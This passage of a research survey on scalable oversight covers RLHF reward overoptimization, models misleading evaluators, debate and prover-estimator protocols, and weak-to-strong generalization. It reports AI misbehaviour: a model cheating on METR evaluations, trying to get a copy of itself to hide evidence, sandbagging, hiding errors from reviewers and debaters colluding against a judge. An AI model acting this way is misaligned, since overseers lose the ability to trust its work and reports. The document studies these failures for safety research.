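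But a student that maximises acceptance produces only the last kind, because an acceptance rate of 100% is higher than 90%. The reviewer then misjudges every output, despite being no less careful than before. The table shows how this could happen gradually if each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of output by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Round | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but always accepted | Accepted | Reviewer is right |
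|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% | 89% |
| 1 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 97% | 0.1% | 3% | 90% | 88% |
| 10 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 91% | 85% |
| 37 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 95% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1% |

Training helps at first because it removes the plain errors. The share of correct outputs peaks in round 3 and then falls, but the acceptance rate, the only column an overseer without ground truth can see, keeps rising. The student doesn't need to intend any of this. But the outcome does depend on the reviewer sometimes rejecting correct outputs. If the reviewer accepted all of them, the hidden errors would have no advantage, and the share of correct outputs would settle at 98%.

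### Optimising against a learned reward

In practice, a reward model replaces the reviewer during most of the training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a student optimises such a model too far. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the overseer and defined its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a student against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

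They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the student writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's outputs have moved from where they started, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

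where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Encouragingly, a student with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

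Random errors in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true score rises by

Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise))

for every point gained on the proxy. With equal variances that is half a point. Optimisation then gives less than it promises, but it never makes the student worse. Since the gold score did fall, Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that the proxies had either a different kind of noise or errors that were not just noise.

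Some newer methods train the student directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. It used GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the truth.

In the gold-model experiments, the overseer was right by definition, and only the proxy made mistakes. A developer could correct such mistakes by having the overseer label the student's new outputs and retraining the proxy. This method would not correct the errors of the reviewer in the table, who judges every new output personally and is still wrong.

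### Can training mislead human evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people become worse at judging a model after it has had this kind of training. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. In the other, a model of similar size wrote short programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

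The reading model was trained against two reward models, one built from general chat preferences and one from human judgements of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table compares people's judgements before and after this training.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
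|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators also spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on those from before training.

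These numbers look like the later rounds of the worked example, but the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passages. The student therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't score its answers by whether they were correct.

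Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the student and the reward model the full passage, used a newer student, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They did not repeat the human study, the programming task or the task-specific reading task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators lack time to check long texts.

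The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in production systems trained on users' feedback. Their result suggests that being right can be the easiest way to earn approval when the judge can check the answer. But in each version of the experiment, the student and the reward model either both had the passage or both lacked it. Neither study tested the situation that superhuman work would create, where the student can get the answer right but the overseer can't check it.

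### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied that combination in theory. In their model, the student knows the full state of the world, while the evaluator sees only some of it, forms a belief about the rest and prefers whatever seems best given that belief. Let J be how well a student does on average and J_obs how well it appears to do. RLHF with unlimited data maximises J_obs. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the student's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

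J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If the student that looks best and the student that is best differ in both J_obs and J, the first has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. It must therefore either cause more overestimation, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, or reduce underestimation in a way that lowers its real performance, which the paper calls *overjustification*. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

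Suppose an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. A failed installation is worth −10 and an untouched system is worth 0. If a failure leaves no trace in the log, and the user thinks a silent log has only a 10% chance of meaning failure, the user would rate that failure at −1 instead of −10. Training would therefore favour silent failures over visible ones. The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour proving how much work they did, the adviser gets a more accurate picture of last week's work, but they have no time left to plan the next week.

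A researcher could try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see, much as noisy-label methods correct for known error rates. Lang, Foote and colleagues proved that this works in some cases but cannot work in others. If two outcomes look identical and the evaluator thinks them equally likely, feedback reveals only their average value. Values of 4 and 4 give the same feedback as 8 and 0, however many comparisons the researcher collects. A method given the evaluator's exact beliefs found the best policy in three of four small simulations, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

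The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the student behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, since they could then infer what they had not seen. A person reviewing a million lines of code written by a superhuman model falls far short of both conditions.

### Scores that depend on catching the model

By 2026, a similar problem was affecting measurements of AI capabilities. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

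| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

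These evaluation scores have the same weakness as training labels. An undetected cheat counts as a success, so their error rate depends on how the model behaves. Adding tasks would narrow the confidence intervals but would not settle how to score the cheating.

The rate of cheating that METR detects is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. If a model cheats on 10% of tasks and METR catches 80% of cases, the detected rate is 8%. If a later model cheats on 20% and METR catches 30%, the detected rate falls to 6%. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

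### The closest academic work

Researchers have studied several settings in which labels or data change in response to the learner. These settings differ in who acts strategically and in what the learner has to know.

**Strategic classification.** People may change their data to get a better decision from a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by how many books their parents own, because this correlates with success. Parents can respond by buying books they never read. In the model, the school publishes its rule first, and each family then changes its data if admission is worth more than the change costs.

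Suppose admission is worth the price of 100 books and the school wants families who originally owned more than 150. It can require 250, because families with more than 150 will buy the rest and the others will find that too expensive. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy for costs of this type, where each state has its own price. For general costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

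The school needs to know the price of books and have correct labels for some pupils. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) removed the first requirement for linear classifiers and a broad family of cost functions. Its learner receives only the altered data, but over time it does nearly as well as the best fixed classifier. An overseer of superhuman work still lacks correct labels, and faking good work may be no harder for the student than doing it.

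Keeping the rule secret gives limited protection. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to improve their result when they cannot see the classifier, and Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. In RLHF, the student gets the same kind of information from the reward it receives for each output.

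These models also limit what gaming can achieve. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), each person can change their data only to certain nearby values, and gaming harms the learner only when someone who should be rejected gets accepted. The second limit also applies in the worked example, but nobody can list in advance all the outputs a superhuman student could reach.

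**Adversarial annotators** choose their labels strategically. The guarantees in the section on aggregation require either enough reliable annotators or payments that reward honesty. Neither helps with the reviewer in the worked example, who is honest and doing their best.

**Performative prediction.** This field, which Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, studies models whose use changes the data they will later see. Nobody needs to be strategic. If x stands for the model's parameters and D(x) for the data that results from deploying it, repeated retraining sets

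xₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest expected loss on D(xₜ)

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) restates the main guarantee, which is that retraining converges if ρ = Lβ/α is below 1. Here L measures how strongly the data responds to the model, and α and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the loss. For example, if a forecast x changes the outcome to 1 + Lx and the loss is the squared error, then ρ = L. With L = 0.5, the forecasts go 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2. With L = 1.5, they go 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. The paper also proves that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

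Performative prediction comes closest to the feedback loop in RLHF, but stability is the wrong guarantee for this purpose. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged. In the worked example, a student that produces only undetectable errors is stable, because the reviewer accepts everything and a retrained reward model would predict acceptance every time.

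**Noisy preferences.** Nobody is strategic in this field either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a student can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence may not exceed K. They proved that the average gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the quality of responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also showed that a student can achieve this rate of growth, up to a constant factor. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 8.7, so allowing a divergence above 8.7 doesn't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

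The same upper bound holds for noisy comparisons. Aouad and colleagues ran experiments like those of 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and noisy labels, 33.6% of which were wrong. The peak gold score still grew roughly with √log M. This is strong evidence that RLHF can tolerate a lot of random error. But their noise model again makes the majority assumption, that the better response is more likely to win each comparison, and they chose the pairs before training. They also needed the gold scores to locate each peak. They leave comparisons collected during training and tests with human preferences to future work.

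### Students that do not cooperate

So far the student has only followed its reward. Burns and colleagues hope that weak labels need only bring out what a strong model already knows. For that to work, the student must do more than follow its reward. It must give its best answer once the labels have made the task clear. Theories of noisy labels don't state this assumption, because for an ordinary classifier there is no difference between what it can do and what it does.

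Standard measurements can overstate how much ability weak labels bring out when the student withholds some of it. Suppose a model could answer 90% of questions correctly but holds back, so that it reaches only 70% even after training on ground truth. If a weak supervisor scores 60% and the model scores 69% after training on the supervisor's labels, the measured performance gap recovered (PGR) is (69 − 60)/(70 − 60) = 0.9. Measured against the 90% the model could reach, the PGR is (69 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.3.

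Statistical guarantees for a set of trusted labels assume that the student behaves the same way on the checked items as on the rest. If the student can recognise when someone is checking, a low error rate on the checked answers is weak evidence about the others, whether 600 or 60,000 were checked. No current theorem about label noise covers this case, because the student's behaviour depends on the checking.

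It is unclear how close current models are to this. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, made a stronger claim in a series of lectures in 2026. According to the host's summary, he argued that current training produces models that want high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. METR's findings concerned one model, and it judged that the model's capabilities limited catastrophic risk more than its alignment did. But METR also said that a traditional evaluation before release could not establish whether models were merely learning to evade monitoring, which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

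## Improving the overseer's judgement: critique, decomposition and debate

According to premise 5, supervision consists of supplying labels. The Dawid–Skene model fits this view because it treats each annotator's error rates as fixed. Scalable oversight tries to lower those rates so that the same reviewer labels the same program more accurately.

### Three ways to find one hidden flaw

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a flawed program that can illustrate critique, decomposition and debate. The program had to build a tree, a set of n nodes branching out from a single root, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number s. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. Some values of s are impossible, and the program rejected s as too small only if it was less than n.

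That test is too weak. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the smallest possible sum is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. For n = 3 the minimum is 5, so the program accepts a request it cannot fulfil when s = 3. A weaker model judging the program on its own traced the sample inputs and one easy case, found no error and accepted it.

In critique, another model looks for flaws before the judge decides. Here the critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave an input on which the program would fail. The judge rederived the minimum, traced the program with n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected it. Critique depends on the critic being able to find the flaw and the judge being able to check it. Checking a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it.

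In decomposition, people or models split the judgement into smaller questions. For this program, they could ask whether it rejects every impossible sum and whether it builds a correct tree for every possible one. To answer the first question, someone has to know the smallest possible sum. For n = 3, they can draw the only two shapes, which have sums of 5 and 6. Different people can answer different questions, so nobody has to understand the whole program.

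Decomposition assumes that the whole is sound if all the parts are, and that at least one question will expose any flaw. If people ask only about a program's sample inputs, they can answer every question correctly and still accept a flawed program. Small error rates also add up. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of sound parts will find fault with 87% of sound programs that have 200 parts.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The model defending the tree program might argue that any sum of at least n is possible because every subtree contains at least one node. Its opponent would reply that the root's subtree contains all n nodes. The judge can settle this by drawing the two trees, without reading the rest of the program.

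A judge can narrow longer disputes in the same way. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the state after step 500,000. If they agree on it, their first disagreement comes later, and if not, it comes at that step or earlier. Each such question halves the range, so 20 questions narrow the dispute to a single step, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

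*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving code. One model writes a large change to a codebase, and another claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second then objects that the production system runs a different version of the library, which a person can check in a minute. Debate assumes that a short exchange like this can expose a false claim, and that the judge can tell who is right about the remaining question.

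### Experiments with weaker judges

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read, except for passages the debaters quoted. Without a debate, model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly and human judges 60%. With a debate, these figures rose to 76% and 88%.

In the same year, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and other tasks on which the judge could see everything. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, possibly a wrong one it was told to defend. Debate also beat the judge answering alone when the judge lacked the text, but the results were mixed on the other tasks. Like the judge in those tasks, the code reviewer can see every line of the program but has too little expertise to judge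 it.

In a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, one model, the proposer, answered a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer only defended its own answer. In debate, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, independently deciding whether to agree and giving its reasons. The researchers could check every verdict automatically.

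They measured judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. If 80% of answers are correct, such a judge is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.44. The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking in debates where it reached the right verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself |
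|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points | 53% |

These results contradict premise 5. In the first three pairs, hearing a critic helped the judge give better labels to the same kind of answers. For two of those pairs, most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which training on approval would otherwise make more common. With the Opus models, the larger effect was accepting more correct answers.

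People often justify scalable oversight by saying that checking answers is easier than producing them. In the experiments reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the stronger model in all five pairs was better at checking answers than at writing them, yet two of the pairs gained nothing. The paper gives two conditions that separate the successes from the failures: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge must be able to use the critic's argument.

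One failure shows why the second condition matters. A program gave correct results for n ≥ 1 but not for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge then wrote a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the program did not have, and confidently accepted the program. The two judges that gained nothing also did less checking of their own when a critic was present. With gpt-oss-20B, the rate of such checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate.

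Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the prompt affected the size of the gains. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the Qwen3.5-122B pair gained less from debate, although the gain was still significant. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether debate will work on a new task by measuring the critic and the judge on a small set of correctly labelled examples from it. Labelling those examples again requires someone who knows the answers, so debate doesn't make premise 3 hold.

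Judges did just as well when they saw only the critic's opening statement, and they reached the same verdict as they did with the replies in 94% to 99% of cases. This suggests that critique alone provided most of the benefit. But none of these models had trained on the outcomes of debates, and training might teach them to make better use of longer exchanges.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some evidence that debate can help a weak judge. In RLAIF, a form of reinforcement learning, an AI model rather than a person judges the outputs of the model being trained. The researchers compared training in which Alice answers and Bob criticises with training in which Alice also replies. With a weakened judge, adding Alice's reply raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Bob easily swayed the weakened judge when Alice could not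 reply, but the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when she could.

Even with the extra reply, the weakened judge's verdicts became less accurate during training, about as fast as the normal judge's did without the reply. Starting with better judgement therefore doesn't remove the problem of outputs optimised for approval. Debate also doesn't reliably help with harder material. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) looked for deliberate flaws in research code and found that debate was little or no better than a single judge, and that the gain from decomposition was within the noise.

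### Measuring progress by sandwiching

All these experiments are forms of sandwiching, because the experimenter has better answers than both the overseer and the model. The experimenter needs to measure the overseer's accuracy alone, the overseer's accuracy with the method, and experts' accuracy. The share of the gap that the method closes can then be calculated in the same way as the PGR. If someone who had read the stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment would get every question right, debate closed (88 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 70%, of the gap for human overseers and 54% for model overseers.

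The model's accuracy is also a useful baseline, because an overseer can improve by copying a strong model without judging anything. When Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching in 2022, they let people chat with an unreliable model while answering multiple-choice questions. The participants did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the model.

A good result shows that a method worked for one gap in ability between overseer and model. In 2025 Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how often oversight would succeed as the gap grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for each loss. They estimated that with a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only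 10% when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. Estimated success rates fell further for larger gaps.

Sandwiching also requires tasks that experts can grade, and most of these tasks are short. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of asking an AI system for a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. People who don't understand the science can't reward the system well for improving such a report. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because they could verify the answers, and acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research proposals, which can't be checked in this way.

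One way around this is to turn a vague question into a test that a computer can run. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an assistant that does this for questions about AI models. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs worse when it believes someone is evaluating it. In Steinhardt's example, a program generates 20 tasks, gives each to the model with and without the words "safety eval", and has another model rate the answers from 0 to 10. The program reports sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the words than without them.

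The assistant would train on the results of many such programs. Steinhardt argues that these training data can't be wrong, because running a program gives the correct answer to the question it encodes. That would avoid label noise altogether, but someone still has to judge whether the program encodes the right question. If the rating model misses the same subtle flaws as a person, the ratings won't fall and the program will report no sandbagging. The project is still being planned, so it doesn't yet have results to compare with those from debate.

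### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate may fail even if the judge is careful, because an argument can be wrong without anyone knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, who organised debates between people, called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Suppose a model argues in 1,000 steps that a program is secure. Its opponent has good reason to believe that the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one step is wrong, but every step looks plausible. If only one step is wrong and the opponent picks one at random, it has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

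The judge has no good rule for this case. If the model wins whenever its opponent can't find a flaw, it can win with false arguments by making them long and complicated. But if the opponent can win just by claiming that a flaw exists somewhere, correct arguments lose too. Barnes and Christiano's debaters ran into this problem in practice, which suggests that training could lead models to the same strategy.

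The original theory of debate avoided the difficulty by assuming both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption in a 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate. The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with limited computing power, but it requires a complete written argument that a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

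Their newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes who has to find the flaw.

1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each of these a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

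Bob no longer has to locate the error. He can reasonably give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right, and a prover who doesn't know which step is wrong can't show that his estimates are unreasonable. But if the steps are independent, the chance that they are all right is only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the argument doesn't establish that the program is secure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

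The drawback is that the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If all 1,000 steps are right, each of Bob's estimates is only 0.1 percentage points too low, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any one of them, but together these errors defeat her argument. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument to win, meaning one in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose Alice instead offers three independent tests, any one of which would establish her claim. If Bob gives each test a 90% chance of being sound, the claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, and lowering each to 80% only reduces this to 99.2%.

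The guarantee against false arguments doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument reduces usefulness but not safety. Some problems may have no stable argument that anyone can find efficiently, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives no way to approve correct work on those problems. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this.

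The theorem also assumes that human judges answer the final, simplest questions correctly. Aggregating several people's answers can remove their independent mistakes, but if everyone would give the same wrong answer, debate will present it as proven. The protocol therefore depends on finding simple questions that people judge well.

### Crowdsourcing workflows and interactive proofs

Academic researchers had also tried to improve judgements before collecting them. In 2010 Bernstein and colleagues introduced Find-Fix-Verify in Soylent, a word processor that sent text to crowd workers for editing. Several workers first mark passages that need work, and the system keeps those that enough workers marked independently. Other workers then rewrite these passages, and a third group votes to remove bad rewrites. The procedure combines decomposition with a form of critique. It prevents a careless worker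 from fixing only the easiest mistake and an overeager one from spoiling sentences that were fine.

Two later systems had workers exchange arguments. In MicroTalk (2016), workers justified their answers, and others reconsidered their own after reading an argument for the opposite view. Cicero (2018) let workers who disagreed discuss the question live. On a task of finding relationships between people and places in text, Cicero's discussions raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the earlier approach. On word puzzles, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

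Argument can help where voting fails, because one worker with a good explanation may persuade a mistaken majority. These three systems therefore contradict premise 5 too, and they come from academic research on crowdsourcing. But none of them dealt with work beyond every participant, since the workers could do the tasks or at least recognise a good answer once somebody explained it.

Complexity theorists came closer to that problem with interactive proofs, which they have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who may have unlimited power and may be lying. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks have different structures, so that no renaming of the nodes would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its node names and asks the prover which network it was. The prover can always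 tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they have the same structure, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The verifier can therefore check the claim without being able to work out the answer itself.

Theorists also studied verifiers who listen to two competing provers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace this work to Chandra and colleagues (1981) and Feige and Kilian (1997), and point to a similar model that Canetti and colleagues used in 2013 to check computations by untrusted servers. Debate adapts the idea to AI systems, with a person as the verifier.

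Interactive proofs thus addressed the supervision of a much more capable party, but in a setting where the rules for checking are exact and the verifier follows them without error. The code reviewer has to judge whether a program does what its user wants, a standard nobody has defined as precisely, and may get small questions wrong as well as large ones.

### Combining better labels with better generalization

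Scalable oversight improves the labels, and weak-to-strong generalization improves what the student learns from them. Some alignment researchers therefore argue that the two are complementary, and that anyone proposing a method of one kind should compare it with methods of the other kind and with combinations of the two. For example, a developer could have people judge a student's work after a debate, then train the student on their verdicts with the confidence loss.

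The gains don't simply add up. Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the PGR is 0.5, so the student reaches 75%. If debate raises the supervisor to 70% and the PGR stays the same, the student reaches 80%. But if debate mainly removes errors that the student would have overcome anyway, and leaves the ones the student copies, the PGR could fall to 0.25. The student would then reach 75%, the same as without debate.

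The two were hard to study together because the weakest supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments were at the level of GPT-2 and could not have followed the instructions for judging a debate. Supervisors that can follow them leave less room for a large gap in ability between the supervisor and the model it supervises. This problem should matter less as models improve.

Oversight methods are also easier to test against an uncooperative model than weak-to-strong generalization is. A red team can try to get bad work past the overseer, and the developer can measure how often it succeeds. Weak-to-strong generalization depends on how the student generalizes from the labels, and a student that is subverting training can generalize incorrectly on exactly the tasks that nobody can check. Some researchers therefore consider oversight methods more reliable against deliberate subversion.

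Others question whether weak-to-strong generalization is an alignment technique. Burns and colleagues introduced it as an analogy for people supervising superhuman models, and on this view it is a phenomenon, or an experimental model of the problem that scalable oversight has to solve. A technique would have to specify what people label and how the student trains on those labels. An appendix to the original paper does describe it as a kind of technique, but gives no concrete procedure. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the confidence loss is a specific method either way. Still, observing a student outperform its supervisor in an experiment doesn't give an overseer a way to produce that result.

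### The dispute over debate between superhuman systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of most plans for aligning AI, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and is now chief scientist of Resolution, argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf (2026), *Transcript*, they first took turns stating beliefs, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

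Yudkowsky had criticised methods of this kind in a 2022 essay. He argued that people can't inspect a superhuman system's plans and tell whether the consequences will be good, and that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other well enough to cooperate. Two debaters might then agree, without communicating, to hide a flaw from the judge. A related objection is that a debater trained to win might find it easier to manipulate the judge, or break into the computer that records the verdict, than to make a good argument.

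Defenders of debate reply that its rules can make honesty the winning strategy, so developers don't need to start with an honest model. The theorems support this under their assumptions, but they describe optimal play by both debaters, which training may not produce. They also assume that the debaters can affect the outcome only through what they say in the debate.

Irving and his co-authors made a more limited claim for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute. They argued that debate could provide a reward that matches what developers want if developers also had a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough strategies. Continued training during deployment would then keep the model's behaviour close enough to what that reward favours in low-stakes settings, where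 no single mistake is catastrophic and developers have time to correct mistakes.

Prover-estimator debate partly meets the first of these requirements. The safety case doesn't cover a model that could do irreversible damage with one action, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most. In code review, such damage could come from a flaw that lets the model take control of the system it runs on, as opposed to one that causes a fault the developers can repair the next week.

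## Whether academic research would have covered the problem without a safety motive

Academic researchers developed interactive proofs and crowdsourcing workflows long before anyone proposed debate for supervising AI systems. They also had most of the mathematics that later helped explain weak-to-strong generalization. But they would have applied these tools to overseers weaker than the model being trained only if something besides concern about AI safety had given them a reason to.

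### From label aggregation to weak-to-strong generalization

| Year | Work | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Dawid and Skene estimate annotators' error rates without correct answers | A student that also learns from the inputs |
| 1995–1997 | Boosting combines many weak models into a strong one | Training without correct labels |
| 1998 | Blum and Mitchell's co-training uses two independent views of the same data | Errors that the student can predict |
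| 2006 | Buciluă and colleagues compress large models into small ones, and a student can outperform its teacher | A student more capable than its teacher |
| 2013 | Natarajan and colleagues prove guarantees for class-conditional noise | Errors that depend on the input |
| 2016 | Data programming trains models on the combined outputs of rules | An explanation of why the model beats the rules |
| 2018–2020 | Furlanello and colleagues, then Xie and colleagues, train students at least as capable as their teachers | Training without correct labels |
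| 2020 | Wei and colleagues prove that self-training can correct wrong labels | Teachers that leave most inputs unlabelled |
| 2023 | Burns and colleagues train strong language models on the labels of much weaker ones | A theory |
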